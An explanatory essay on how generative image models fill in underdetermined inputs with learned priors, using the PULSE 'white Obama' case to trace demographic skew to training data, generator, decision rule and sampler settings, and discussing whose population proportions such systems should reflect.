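# Whose priors fill the gaps when generative models complete underdetermined inputs

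## What a blurred, cropped or vague input leaves open

Generative models turn partial inputs into full outputs. They can enlarge a small photograph, fill in the masked mouth on a face, or make a picture from a short prompt. Often the input is underdetermined, meaning that several different originals are compatible with it. Suppose a program saves space by replacing four neighbouring brightness values with their average, and the stored average is 100. The original patch may have been an even grey (100, 100, 100, 100) or striped (0, 200, 0, 200), and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, more than eight million combinations of four whole numbers have that average.

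A program that has to return four pixels must pick one of these combinations, even though the stored number fits them all equally well. A completion is the program's full output, including the detail it supplied.

Working systems fill much larger gaps. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarged photographs of faces from 16×16 pixels to 1024×1024, so each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels. The program could produce visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small image.

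In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2000), Baker and Kanade showed that a low-resolution image provides less useful information about its enlargement as the magnification grows. Assuming that images are smooth helps a little, but makes the results too smooth at high magnification. Their algorithm instead learned what particular kinds of scene, such as faces and printed text, usually look like. In *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), they enlarged faces four to eight times and described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". Specialists still call enlarging faces "face hallucination".

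The technique now ships in phones. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a zoom of up to 100× that works from the few shapes and colours present and "fills in the rest of the missing information". Google advertises 120× zoom on the later Pixel 11 Pro, with generative AI rebuilding the picture beyond 30×. Android Authority reported that Google had confirmed the Pixel 10 Pro does not use its generative zoom model on people.

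### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write x for the original and y for the input. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, give a formula that covers most restoration tasks: y = A(x) + noise, where A is whatever degraded the original. In the four-pixel case A is averaging and the noise is zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible original:

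p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

The prior, p(x), is the probability that x is the original before we look at the input, y. A generative model's prior is what it has learned from its training data about which originals are common. The likelihood, p(y | x), is how probable the input would be if x were the original. The posterior, p(x | y), is the probability that x is the original after we look at the input. The remaining term, p(y), is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

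Suppose even patches are three times as common as striped ones in the training data, and no other patterns are possible. Averaging turns either patch into exactly 100, so both likelihoods are 1. The posterior is therefore three quarters for the even patch and one quarter for the striped one, the same as the prior. The input rules out every patch with an average of 90 or 110, but it provides no evidence for choosing between these two.

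More often the evidence leans one way but is too weak to outweigh the prior. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blurred picture of an animal that is either a cat or a dog. Dogs make up 80% of the originals. The blur is so heavy that even the most cat-like input is only twice as probable if the animal is a cat as it is if the animal is a dog. For that input, the posterior probability of a dog is 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so "dog" is still the better guess.

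### What a consistency check can establish

A completion is consistent if degrading it the same way as the original gives back the input. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) allow a mismatch no larger than the noise. Menon and colleagues test for consistency with what they call the downscaling loss. They shrink the output, compare it with the input, and accept only a very small difference.

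The true original always passes the test, because the input came from it. A completion that fails must therefore contain an error, provided the tester has the degradation and the noise level right. Passing shows only that the completion is one of the candidates, which include both the even patch and the striped patch.

*GAN Prior based Null-Space Learning for Consistent Super-Resolution* (2022) splits an image into a part that comes directly from the input and a part that vanishes on downscaling, which the model is free to supply. The striped patch is the even patch plus the pattern −100, +100, −100, +100. This pattern averages to zero, so a program can add as much or as little of it as the brightness range allows and still pass the test.

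Iagaru and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on error that applies to every method. When two originals fit the same input, any single output must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them, so the two most different originals set the limit. Only a better measurement, or a sound reason to exclude some of the candidates, can remove that error.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, a false completion passed the check. They shrank the digits, added noise, and trained a network to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network rebuilt one 4 as a 9, and when that 9 was shrunk again, it matched the input to within the noise. A second network, trained without noise on the same reduced set, made no such mistakes on the first 100 test digits and restored even the 1s, 3s and 4s missing from its training data. No two digits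 in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so without noise each input matched only one original. The gap in the training data led to a false completion when noise made more than one digit consistent with the input.

Only some details leave a trace in the input. Working with satellite images enlarged from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5, the same researchers altered the sharp version so that buildings in good condition appeared to be in poor condition. The change was practically invisible in the coarse version, so no method could recover the buildings' condition from that version alone. When they tried to erase a group of houses, they could not, because any completion consistent with the coarse image had to show something similar in that place. An auditor therefore has to check consistency separately for each detail, since an image can establish that a house is present without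 establishing its condition.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reviews the common image-quality measures of pixel error, perceptual similarity and realism, and concludes that none directly tests whether the visible details agree with the true original. For example, the 64-fold enlargements by Menon and colleagues all passed the downscaling test, and an automatic score rated them more natural than the real photographs (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better). Yet the same program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man.

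### How GANs and diffusion models carry a prior

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The GAN's prior is the mix of images that the generator produces as the random numbers vary, so a kind of face that few random inputs yield has a low prior probability. A GAN may not cover everything in its training data, and some faces may be almost absent from its output. PULSE takes an already trained face GAN and searches its random inputs for one that produces an image matching the given photograph when shrunk.

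A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images that have had noise added in many small steps. To make a new image it starts from pure noise and cleans it repeatedly, and its prior lies in those cleaning steps, each of which moves the picture towards what the training data made probable. For restoration, a second adjustment at each step pulls the picture towards the input. Daras and colleagues write the two adjustments as Bayes' rule in terms of gradients (∇, the direction of steepest increase):

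∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right comes from the prior and the second from the evidence. While the picture is still partly noise, the evidence term generally cannot be computed exactly, and dozens of published methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. This matters for an audit because two programs built on the same diffusion model can produce the possible completions of a photograph in different proportions, and neither is guaranteed to match the true posterior.

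*Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) calls the diffusion model an "implicit prior", and the same description fits a GAN. Neither model explicitly stores the probability of a dark-skinned face or a striped patch, so an auditor has to estimate it from outputs.

### From denoising to text prompts

The same reasoning applies to tasks that look quite different. They differ in how much the input fixes.

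| Task | What the input fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Every pixel, to within the noise | Faint marks and fine texture |
| Super-resolution (enlarging) | Local averages | Detail smaller than an input pixel |
| Inpainting (filling a masked area) | The visible pixels | The masked area, except what its surroundings imply |
| Instruction-based photo editing | A photograph and a requested change | How the change looks, and how much else survives |
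| Text prompt | The things it names | Everything it does not name |
| Question about an image | Often the answer itself | Whatever the picture does not show |

The order is rough because a small mask over a patch of sky leaves less open than a 64-fold enlargement, and very heavy noise can leave more open than either.

In inpainting, the surrounding pixels do much to determine what fills the gap. Dupont and Suresha (2019), in *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs*, built a model that fills missing pixels one at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the visible pixels and on those already filled. From one partly hidden photograph of a man, it produced both male and female faces, with varying hair, eye colour and skin tone. When one eye was visible, however, the hidden eye usually came out the same colour. Dupont and Suresha also edited portraits by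 masking the eyes, nose and mouth and generating new ones.

A mask keeps everything outside it unchanged, but an instruction such as "put him in a suit" sets no such boundary. Unless the software adds one, the model can change the man's face along with his jacket.

A text prompt has no pixels to preserve and usually no true original, so a completion cannot be wrong in the way that a restored photograph can. In current systems, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer the image generator. According to *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), some of these generators are diffusion models and others predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. Both kinds have to supply the attributes that the prompt doesn't name. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives two examples: "a doctor" may consistently yield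 a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always yield a tall, white, tiered one.

Checking that an image matches its prompt, like checking that a restored image is consistent with its input, doesn't test the details the model filled in. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) ran four image generators on 1,831 neutral prompts and had another model score the results for stereotyping from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, the best rate of the four, and also had the highest stereotyping score, 3.49.

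Questions about an image fit the scale less neatly, because a model can answer wrongly even when the picture settles the answer. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most leading models reply 114, the answer arithmetic would give. To measure this habit, the researchers put each question to a model first without the image and then with it, and record how far the image shifts the log-odds of the correct answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers). In Bayes' rule that shift is the contribution of the likelihood, so the test estimates how much weight the model gave to the picture.

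The researchers also counted how often a model repeated the answer it had given without the picture, even when the picture showed that answer was wrong. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of cases, Gemini-3-flash-preview in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. The researchers deliberately chose rare scenes, so the rates for everyday photographs are probably lower. This fault differs from the one in face enlargement, because the 110 in the boy's answer was already legible and a sharper photograph would not have helped.

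### Which population, and which rule

Where an input does leave the answer open, two questions remain. One is which population the prior should describe. In the cat-and-dog example, if the prior probability of a dog were 50% instead of 80%, the same blurred picture would give a posterior probability of one third instead of two thirds. Bayes' rule can be applied with either figure. By default the figure comes from the training data, but the proportions may be quite different among the people who will actually use the program, or among the residents of the city where a camera hangs.

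The output also depends on the rule that turns the posterior into a single completion. Daras and colleagues describe three such rules, which give different results on the four pixels. If the even patch has a posterior probability of three quarters, choosing the most probable reconstruction always gives 100-100-100-100. Averaging the candidates, weighted by probability, gives 75-125-75-125, which passes the consistency check but matches neither candidate; on photographs, this rule produces blur. Posterior sampling draws a completion at random according to its posterior probability, so it returns the even patch three times in four and the stripes otherwise.

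In the cat and dog example, Jalal and colleagues point out that a rule that maximizes accuracy returns a dog for every input, although one original in five is a cat. Posterior sampling returns cats as well, but it is less accurate. On the most cat-like input, always answering "dog" is right two times in three, while sampling is right five times in nine. Two sampling runs on the same photograph can also disagree.

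## Tracing a skewed completion to its source

In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of PULSE appeared online, and a Twitter user fed it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. It returned the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), it also produced distinctly white faces from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Incident 165* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the case to 20 June and notes that experts disagreed about the source of the bias.

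The skew could have come from the training photographs, from the generator that learned from them, or from the way PULSE searched that generator for a match. An auditor needs to know which, because better training photographs will not fix a faulty search.

Menon and colleagues had missed the problem in their own tests, which used CelebA HQ, a standard set of celebrity portraits that is almost 90% white. After the Obama picture spread, they acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and added a section to their paper examining four possible causes.

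### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE uses Nvidia's face generator, StyleGAN, and does no training of its own. StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. It turns a list of 512 random numbers into a face. Each list is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the latent space, and nearby points give similar faces.

Almost all random points lie close to the surface of a sphere. The square of a point's distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 512. PULSE therefore searches only the surface with radius √512, or about 22.6. An earlier method instead penalised improbable points, which pulled the search towards the centre, the most probable single point. But random points hardly ever land near the centre, and faces generated from there may not look realistic.

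The search runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point on the sphere.
2. Generate the 1024×1024 face that belongs to it.
3. Shrink that face to the size of the input and measure the difference between the two.
4. Calculate which small move would reduce the difference, make that move, and return to the surface of the sphere.
5. Repeat for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds, and accept the face if the remaining difference is small enough.

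StyleGAN converts the 512 numbers into another 512 and feeds identical copies of these to the 18 layers of its image-making network. Menon and colleagues could not match the inputs well with identical copies, so they let the copies differ and added a penalty that grows with the angles between them. PULSE can therefore reach somewhat more faces than StyleGAN produces by itself.

None of these steps compares how common the candidates are. The search treats every point on the sphere equally and ends at whichever matching face it reaches. The prior still affects the result, because a kind of face that fills most of the sphere is more likely to lie near a random starting point. In an extreme test from AI Weirdness' *Depixellation?*, PULSE turned a pixelated plush giraffe into a human face because this StyleGAN produces only human faces.

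### The four tests

Menon and colleagues first considered whether the skew came from restricting the search to one sphere in the latent space. That search might have missed people of colour if StyleGAN had placed them in thinly populated regions. The researchers tried spheres of other radii and saw no effect.

Next they checked whether some of the wrong faces came from failed searches, since the first public version of PULSE returned its last attempt even when that attempt did not match the input. They took 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a collection with more balanced labels for race, gender and age, shrank each photograph 64-fold and ran PULSE on it five times. PULSE found a match in 79.2% of runs for Black faces, 83.4% for White faces, 90.2% for Latino faces, and between 87.0% and 87.4% for each of the four other groups.

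White faces had the second-lowest success rate, so failed searches cannot explain a skew towards White faces. With only 100 photographs per group, the four-point gap between Black and White faces could easily be chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the test records only whether PULSE found a matching face, so a White face returned for a Black person counts as a success.

They then tested whether the sphere held suitable faces that the search was failing to reach, by starting the search from many random points, and again reported no effect. The Verge describes how the artist Mario Klingemann ran his own search on the same StyleGAN from different random starting points and got more non-white faces from the same pixelated image of Obama. Neither side gave counts, and Klingemann's search method differed from PULSE's, so the two reports do not strictly contradict each other. But his result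 establishes that StyleGAN could make non-white faces that fitted the input.

The remaining candidate was StyleGAN itself. For *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures* (2020), Salminen, Jung and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with it and found them skewed towards young people, especially white women. Menon and colleagues cite the study's breakdown by race (72.6% White, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian) and conclude that StyleGAN probably assigns more prior probability to white faces, and that anything built on it inherits the imbalance.

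The training photographs have a similar mix. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had paid raters label 1,000 FFHQ photographs by perceived race. The raters labeled 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The researchers then trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% and 20% Black and otherwise white. Each time, the generated faces matched the training set's proportions to within sampling error, which suggests that the generator copied the imbalance in its data without adding to it.

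A generator that produces white faces 72.6% of the time does not fully explain what people saw. Even if the input contained no information about race, random draws from that generator would be non-white more than one time in four. If restarting PULSE made no difference, as Menon and colleagues reported, then something in the search was turning a large majority into a near-certainty.

### How the choice of rule adds to the skew

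Jalal and colleagues attribute that extra skew to the rule that picks one completion from the posterior. In their cat-and-dog example, dogs outnumber cats four to one and the blurred picture never favours a cat by more than two to one, so a program that always returns the more probable animal never returns a cat. This majority amplification raises the share of dogs from 80% of the originals to 100% of the completions.

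A most-probable reconstruction generally shows the smaller group only when the evidence for it outweighs the prior odds against it. StyleGAN produces about seven white faces for every Black one (72.6% against 10.1%), so a blurred photograph would have to be more than seven times as probable given a Black original as given a white one for the reconstruction to show a Black face. If it were only three times as probable, the reconstruction would show a white face every time, whereas posterior sampling would return a Black face about three times in ten, counting only those two groups.

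To test this on real pictures, the researchers trained a generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then shrank 125 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, the same ratio, to 8×8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs and only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling with the same generator got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong.

PULSE made 111 mistakes in total, and posterior sampling made 129. Answering "dog" for every photograph would have produced 125, also fewer than posterior sampling. An overall accuracy score would therefore rank PULSE first and hide that it got four cats in five wrong.

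The experiment also varied the generator. The following shares come from the error counts at 8×8 pixels.

| Cats in the training data and the test photographs | Cats among PULSE's completions | Cats among posterior sampling's completions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 84% |

With a balanced generator, both methods returned close to the true share of cats. When the generator was unbalanced, posterior sampling still did so, but PULSE returned too many of whichever animal was in the majority. The skew therefore required both an uneven prior and a rule that exaggerates it, and removing either brought the shares roughly into line.

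However, PULSE does not always return the most probable completion. Jalal and colleagues shrank the photographs to a single pixel, which leaves almost no evidence. A rule that always chose the most probable completion would then have returned a dog every time from the generator with 80% dogs, but PULSE turned 58 of the 500 dogs into cats. With the balanced generator, it returned dogs for 64% of the single-pixel inputs, although neither animal was more common. Its search evidently has biases that no simple formula predicts. Posterior sampling behaved as the theory requires. Guessing at random in the proportions 80 to 20 should give about 100 errors on each animal, and posterior sampling made 102 on cats and 106 on dogs.

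The evidence on human faces is weaker. Jalal and colleagues also ran posterior sampling on the Obama photograph and on FFHQ faces, and judged that it preserved the features better than PULSE did. But they used a different generative model for each method, so the difference could come from the rule, the model, or both. An imbalance in StyleGAN and an exaggerating search are both well-supported causes of the Obama result, but these experiments do not show how much each contributed.

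### Why a realistic picture has to contain guesses

A program that tries to avoid the problem by favouring no candidate produces pictures that look like no original. Suppose the posterior gives one pixel in the enlarged picture a brightness of 200 with probability two thirds and 80 with probability one third. The three rules introduced earlier then behave as follows.

| Rule | Output | Exactly right | Average squared error |
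|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the candidates | Always 160 | Never | 3,200 |
| Most-probable reconstruction | Always 200 | 2 times in 3 | 4,800 |
| Posterior sampling | 200 two times in three, otherwise 80 | 5 times in 9 | 6,400 |

The average has the smallest squared error, and Menon and colleagues show that this holds in general. Training a network to minimise squared pixel error therefore pushes it towards the average of all the faces that fit the input. Across a whole face, compromises like the 160 blur the eyelashes, hair and edges of the lips.

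A realistic picture must show either 200 or 80, and the input does not determine which. However the value is chosen, the detail is invented. A wrong choice is off by 120, while the average is off by at most 80. Always choosing the most probable value gives a smaller error on average than sampling, but it never produces 80, even though a third of the originals have that value. If the pixel lies on a cheek, this rule removes every darker face from the results.

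The same trade-off appeared when 40 people rated eight-fold enlargements on a scale from 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 for the real photographs, while FSRNet, a network designed for pixel accuracy, scored 2.77. But FSRNet scored higher than PULSE, 25.93 to 22.01, on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better. Bicubic enlargement, which only interpolates smoothly between the input pixels, also scored higher than PULSE on this measure, with 23.40, although the raters gave it 1.34.

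### Settings that change the mix without retraining

Besides the generator and the rule, ordinary quality settings can change who appears in a completion, even when the trained model stays the same.

The best-documented setting for GANs is truncation, which moves each random draw towards the generator's average face. When Maluleke and colleagues tested a generator trained on FFHQ, 4% of the generated faces were Black without truncation, and none were at a setting of 0.5, which moves each draw halfway to the average. When 80% of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the Black share instead, so it increases the share of whichever group is in the majority.

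People have a reason to use truncation, because truncated faces look more convincing. Raters saw pairs of generated faces and chose the one more likely to be fake. They picked the untruncated face over the heavily truncated one 58.7% of the time. Such comparisons are not racially neutral, however. When raters compared real photographs of Black and white people in the same way, they picked the Black face as more likely to be fake 55.2% of the time. Maluleke and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected bias among the raters or the quality of the photographs.

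Diffusion models have more settings of this kind. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept the trained weights fixed and varied only the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used a second model to judge whether each person was male. As they raised the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250, the male share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. The male share kept rising after an automatic score for image quality had levelled off early.

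Their explanation is that taking a few large steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures toward rarer results. If so, the shorter run is less skewed only by accident, and the run with many steps is closer to what the model learned.

The swing was larger in a model trained on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own background colour. Changing only the number of steps moved the share of digits on their usual background colour from 46% to 74%. The paper is inconsistent about that share in the training data for this run, so the result shows how far a setting can move the output but not at what point amplification began.

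Adding fresh noise during denoising also strengthened the bias in the digit models. Roos and colleagues had expected the opposite, since randomness might seem likely to produce rarer pictures. The noise had an effect only in the middle of the process; the colour was not yet determined at the very start and was already fixed by the last steps.

The setting that users are most likely to know is guidance, which makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step the model calculates one adjustment with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

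guided adjustment = prompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

Raising the guidance weight w increased the bias. With low guidance and few steps, the output could be less biased than the training data, and with strong guidance it was more biased. Guidance can also strengthen a trait that is no more common than the rest, if that trait sets a prompt's images apart from other images. In the version with ten colours, each colour was paired with its digit equally often, but strong guidance intensified the bright colours and made grey, the usual colour for the digit 9, disappear. Grey is the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes away from the average.

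An auditor needs to know how skewed the training data was before saying that a model amplified the skew. Roos and colleagues don't claim amplification for the lawyers, because they did not estimate what share of the lawyers in the training images were men. They cite earlier work by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, who compared the gender mix in Stable Diffusion's output with that in its training data. They found that much of the apparent amplification arose because the test prompts were shorter and less detailed than the training captions, but some remained after they accounted for this difference.

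### When a sampler does not sample

In image restoration, a method's name may not describe what it does. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) is among the most popular ways to restore images with a diffusion model. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that it behaves more like a search for the most probable reconstruction than like posterior sampling. When they ran DPS 50 times on an eight-fold enlargement task, its outputs varied far less than those of StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically for enlargement.

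DPS has a setting for how strongly each step pulls the picture towards the input. In these tests it produced good pictures only when the pull was strong. But a correct sampler's adjustments must average zero over many random pictures. StableSR came close, with a measured average of 0.39, whereas DPS with a strong pull had 5.86. With a weak pull, DPS came as close as StableSR, but the pictures were poor. An operator who tunes the setting by eye will therefore tend to move away from correct sampling.

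Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, offer a way to check these samplers. They build a reference posterior from a finite set of training images. With enough images, it comes as close to the true posterior as desired. In the simplest case, the training images are the only possible originals and all are equally common. The posterior probability of each image is then its likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods. Adding up these probabilities for a group of images gives the share of completions that the group should receive.

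Compared with this reference, several popular methods gave the wrong weight to different kinds of completion. Some committed too early to one cluster of the training data, and some produced a kind of image that the input had ruled out. These errors could occur even when the degradation was simple and only one cluster fitted the input, provided that the training data contained several clusters. A skew between groups can therefore come from the approximation, even when the model is sound and the input is clear enough.

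### An order for the checks

The steps below start with the measuring instrument and add one part of the system at a time, so each new gap has a single likely cause.

1. Test the labels. Run the attribute classifier on real photographs with known labels, and note its error rate for each group. The raters employed by Maluleke and colleagues agreed with FairFace's labels on only 76% of photographs, so a difference of a few points between groups may come from the labelling.

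2. Set aside failed completions. Shrink each output, compare it with the input, and count the failures by group. Analyse the rest separately, since a completion that does not fit its input says little about the prior.

3. Sample the generator without any input. Turn truncation and guidance off and use many denoising steps. Label the results and a random sample of the training data in the same way. If a group is rarer in the output than in the data, the model lost it during training. For a text-to-image model, keep the prompt and compare the output with training images that have similar captions.

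4. Switch on the settings that the working system uses, and sample again. Any change from the previous step comes from those settings. Vary them one at a time to find out which is responsible.

5. Restore photographs whose originals are known. Choose them in the same proportions as the generator's own output, because with any other mix even perfect posterior sampling will look skewed. Run each photograph many times from different random starts and keep every result. Under posterior sampling, each group's share of the completions should equal its share of the originals, and as many cats should become dogs as dogs become cats. A surplus for the largest group indicates majority amplification by the rule or the search.

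6. Repeat the test with inputs shrunk to a single pixel. Posterior sampling should now return the groups in roughly the generator's proportions. A method that returns one group almost every time is choosing the most probable answer, whatever its name.

7. Swap one part at a time. Keep the generator and change the rule, then keep the rule and change to a generator with a different mix. If the surplus disappears in the first case, the rule was adding it. If it moves to the new majority in the second, the rule exaggerates whatever prior it receives. A surplus that stays with the same group suggests a fault specific to that group, in the data, the search or the labels.

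8. If the shares match the training data at every stage, look at the data. The program is then reproducing the proportions it learned, and no change of sampler or search will show whether those proportions suit the people it is meant to serve.

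## Choosing whose proportions should apply

Suppose identical security cameras in three cities record the same blurred picture of a face. Group A makes up 80%, 50% and 10% of the people in these cities, and everyone else belongs to group B. The blurred picture is twice as probable if the person belongs to B as it is if they belong to A.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the picture equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In the first city, the odds start at 4:1 for A, and the picture halves them to 2:1, a probability of 67%. In the second, they fall from 1:1 to 1:2, or 33%. In the third, they fall from 1:9 to 1:18, or 5%.

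| A's share of the city | Probability of A if the picture favours B by 2 to 1 | Probability of A if the picture favours B by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

A program that returns the most probable reconstruction from the weak evidence shows a member of A in the first city and a member of B in the other two, even though the pixels are identical. It shows a member of B in all three cities when the evidence is strong, so the choice of population matters most for the lowest-quality pictures.

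By default, a restoration program applies the proportions from its training data to all three cities. An operator who accepts that default has still chosen a population, though probably one that nobody could describe.

### The LeCun–Gebru exchange

The white Obama picture led to a public argument in June 2020 about whether the training data explained it. According to Synced (2020), the argument began when Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

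Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected in a reply reproduced by The Gradient, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she had recently given. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, a column critical of LeCun, quotes the tutorial's main message, that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math" but also about society.

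LeCun answered that he had never said data was the only cause. He listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. But he maintained that in this case the bias clearly came from the data. He ended by asking for a rational, unemotional discussion. Several researchers found this condescending towards a Black woman who was an expert on the subject, while others thought he was arguing patiently and in good faith. Gebru left the exchange. LeCun later wrote that he admired her work and hoped they could fight bias together.

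LeCun was right about the training data for PULSE's generator, but he left out PULSE's search, which could exaggerate a majority in that data. He also left it out of his example of a Senegalese dataset. A program that sampled from the posterior would sometimes return a face that wasn't African, unless every photograph in that dataset showed an African face.

Gebru's objection was about harm, which also depends on what people use a system for and whom they use it on. Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so critics have to examine the setting in which an organisation uses the algorithm.

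Calling data biased also assumes that some other mix would have been right. LeCun's preferred remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training. Someone would then have to choose the categories and decide that equal shares were the correct goal, and neither decision comes from the data.

### The candidates

An advantage of keeping the training-data proportions is that nobody has to name any groups. Jalal and colleagues favour posterior sampling partly for this reason. If the model's prior matches the mix of people in the submitted photographs, the completions have the right mix however someone later divides people up. But there is seldom much reason to expect that match. FFHQ's mix, for example, depends on who posted portraits on Flickr.

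Developers also change the mix without meaning to. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the model's training images created or amplified demographic biases. Models also don't necessarily reproduce the proportions in their training data. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) compared 88,714 images from the training data of Stable Diffusion XL with 10,000 that the model generated from the prompt "a photo of a person". The share of white people fell from 63% in the training sample to 47% in the output, while the share of men rose from half to 65%. Differences between the prompt and the training captions may again explain part of the gap. Even so, an operator who wants the output to match training-data proportions cannot assume that it will.

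For restoring a photograph of a real person, the best default is the proportions of the population that the system will serve, because a true original exists and these proportions make the probabilities accurate. Of 300 photographs from the city where A makes up 80%, all as ambiguous as the blurred face above, about 200 will show members of A. Posterior sampling with the city's proportions also returns A about 200 times, but with equal shares it returns A only about 100 times.

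The EU's AI Act takes this approach to data for systems it classes as high-risk. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. Although the Act does not mention priors, rules of this kind shape them.

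Figures for the served population can be hard to get, for instance when a camera outside a railway station films commuters as well as residents. They can also record an injustice. *Algorithmic Reparation*, a 2021 paper, warns against treating arrest rates as crime rates, because arrest rates also reflect where police patrol. A police force that took its prior from its own arrest records would be more likely to reconstruct a suspect as a member of a group it already arrests often.

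Companies with customers everywhere have sometimes chosen the proportions of the world's population. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This shows that users noticed more variety, but not that the proportions matched the world's. Firefighters are also not a random sample of the world's population, so OpenAI's choice was not simply a matter of accuracy.

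Equal shares are easier to defend for a prompt like this, because a picture of an imaginary firefighter has no true original. AlDahoul and colleagues call them perhaps the most intuitive target, although their tool accepts any other. In their preregistered experiment, seeing varied generated faces reduced viewers' racial and gender biases, while seeing unvaried ones increased them. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no detectable difference. The experiment supports variety, but does not show that equal shares work better than some other varied mix.

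The weakness of equal shares is that they depend on the number of groups. AlDahoul and colleagues used FairFace, which has seven racial categories, but merged two of them, East Asian and Southeast Asian. With equal shares, the merged category receives 17% of the pictures, while the two separate categories would together have received 29%.

*Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) goes further and rejects equal treatment as the goal. It argues that a neutral procedure preserves existing advantages in an unequal society, so systems should give more to people whom institutions have denied. Its main example is a hiring program that learned to mark women down and that Amazon later abandoned. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and might lower scores based on stereotypical signs of white masculinity. Davis and Williams restate the case for repair over fairness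 in a 2026 book.

These proposals concern decisions about people, so applying them to images takes some care. Depicting a higher share of women among engineers than the profession employs fits the argument well. But giving an excluded group extra weight when restoring a suspect's face could harm that group, and the 2021 paper itself calls for algorithms that protect Black men from prison. The historical record also doesn't determine how large the extra weight should be. The paper predicts public resistance and conflict with laws that forbid institutions to collect or use data on race and sex.

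Because people disagree about which proportions should apply, one option is to let a user or institution declare its own target. Nizam and Davis (2026) argue for this option in *Who Defines Fairness?*. They say the choice should be open to inspection, but they do not claim to know the right target. They concede that the same control would let someone declare a target that excludes a group.

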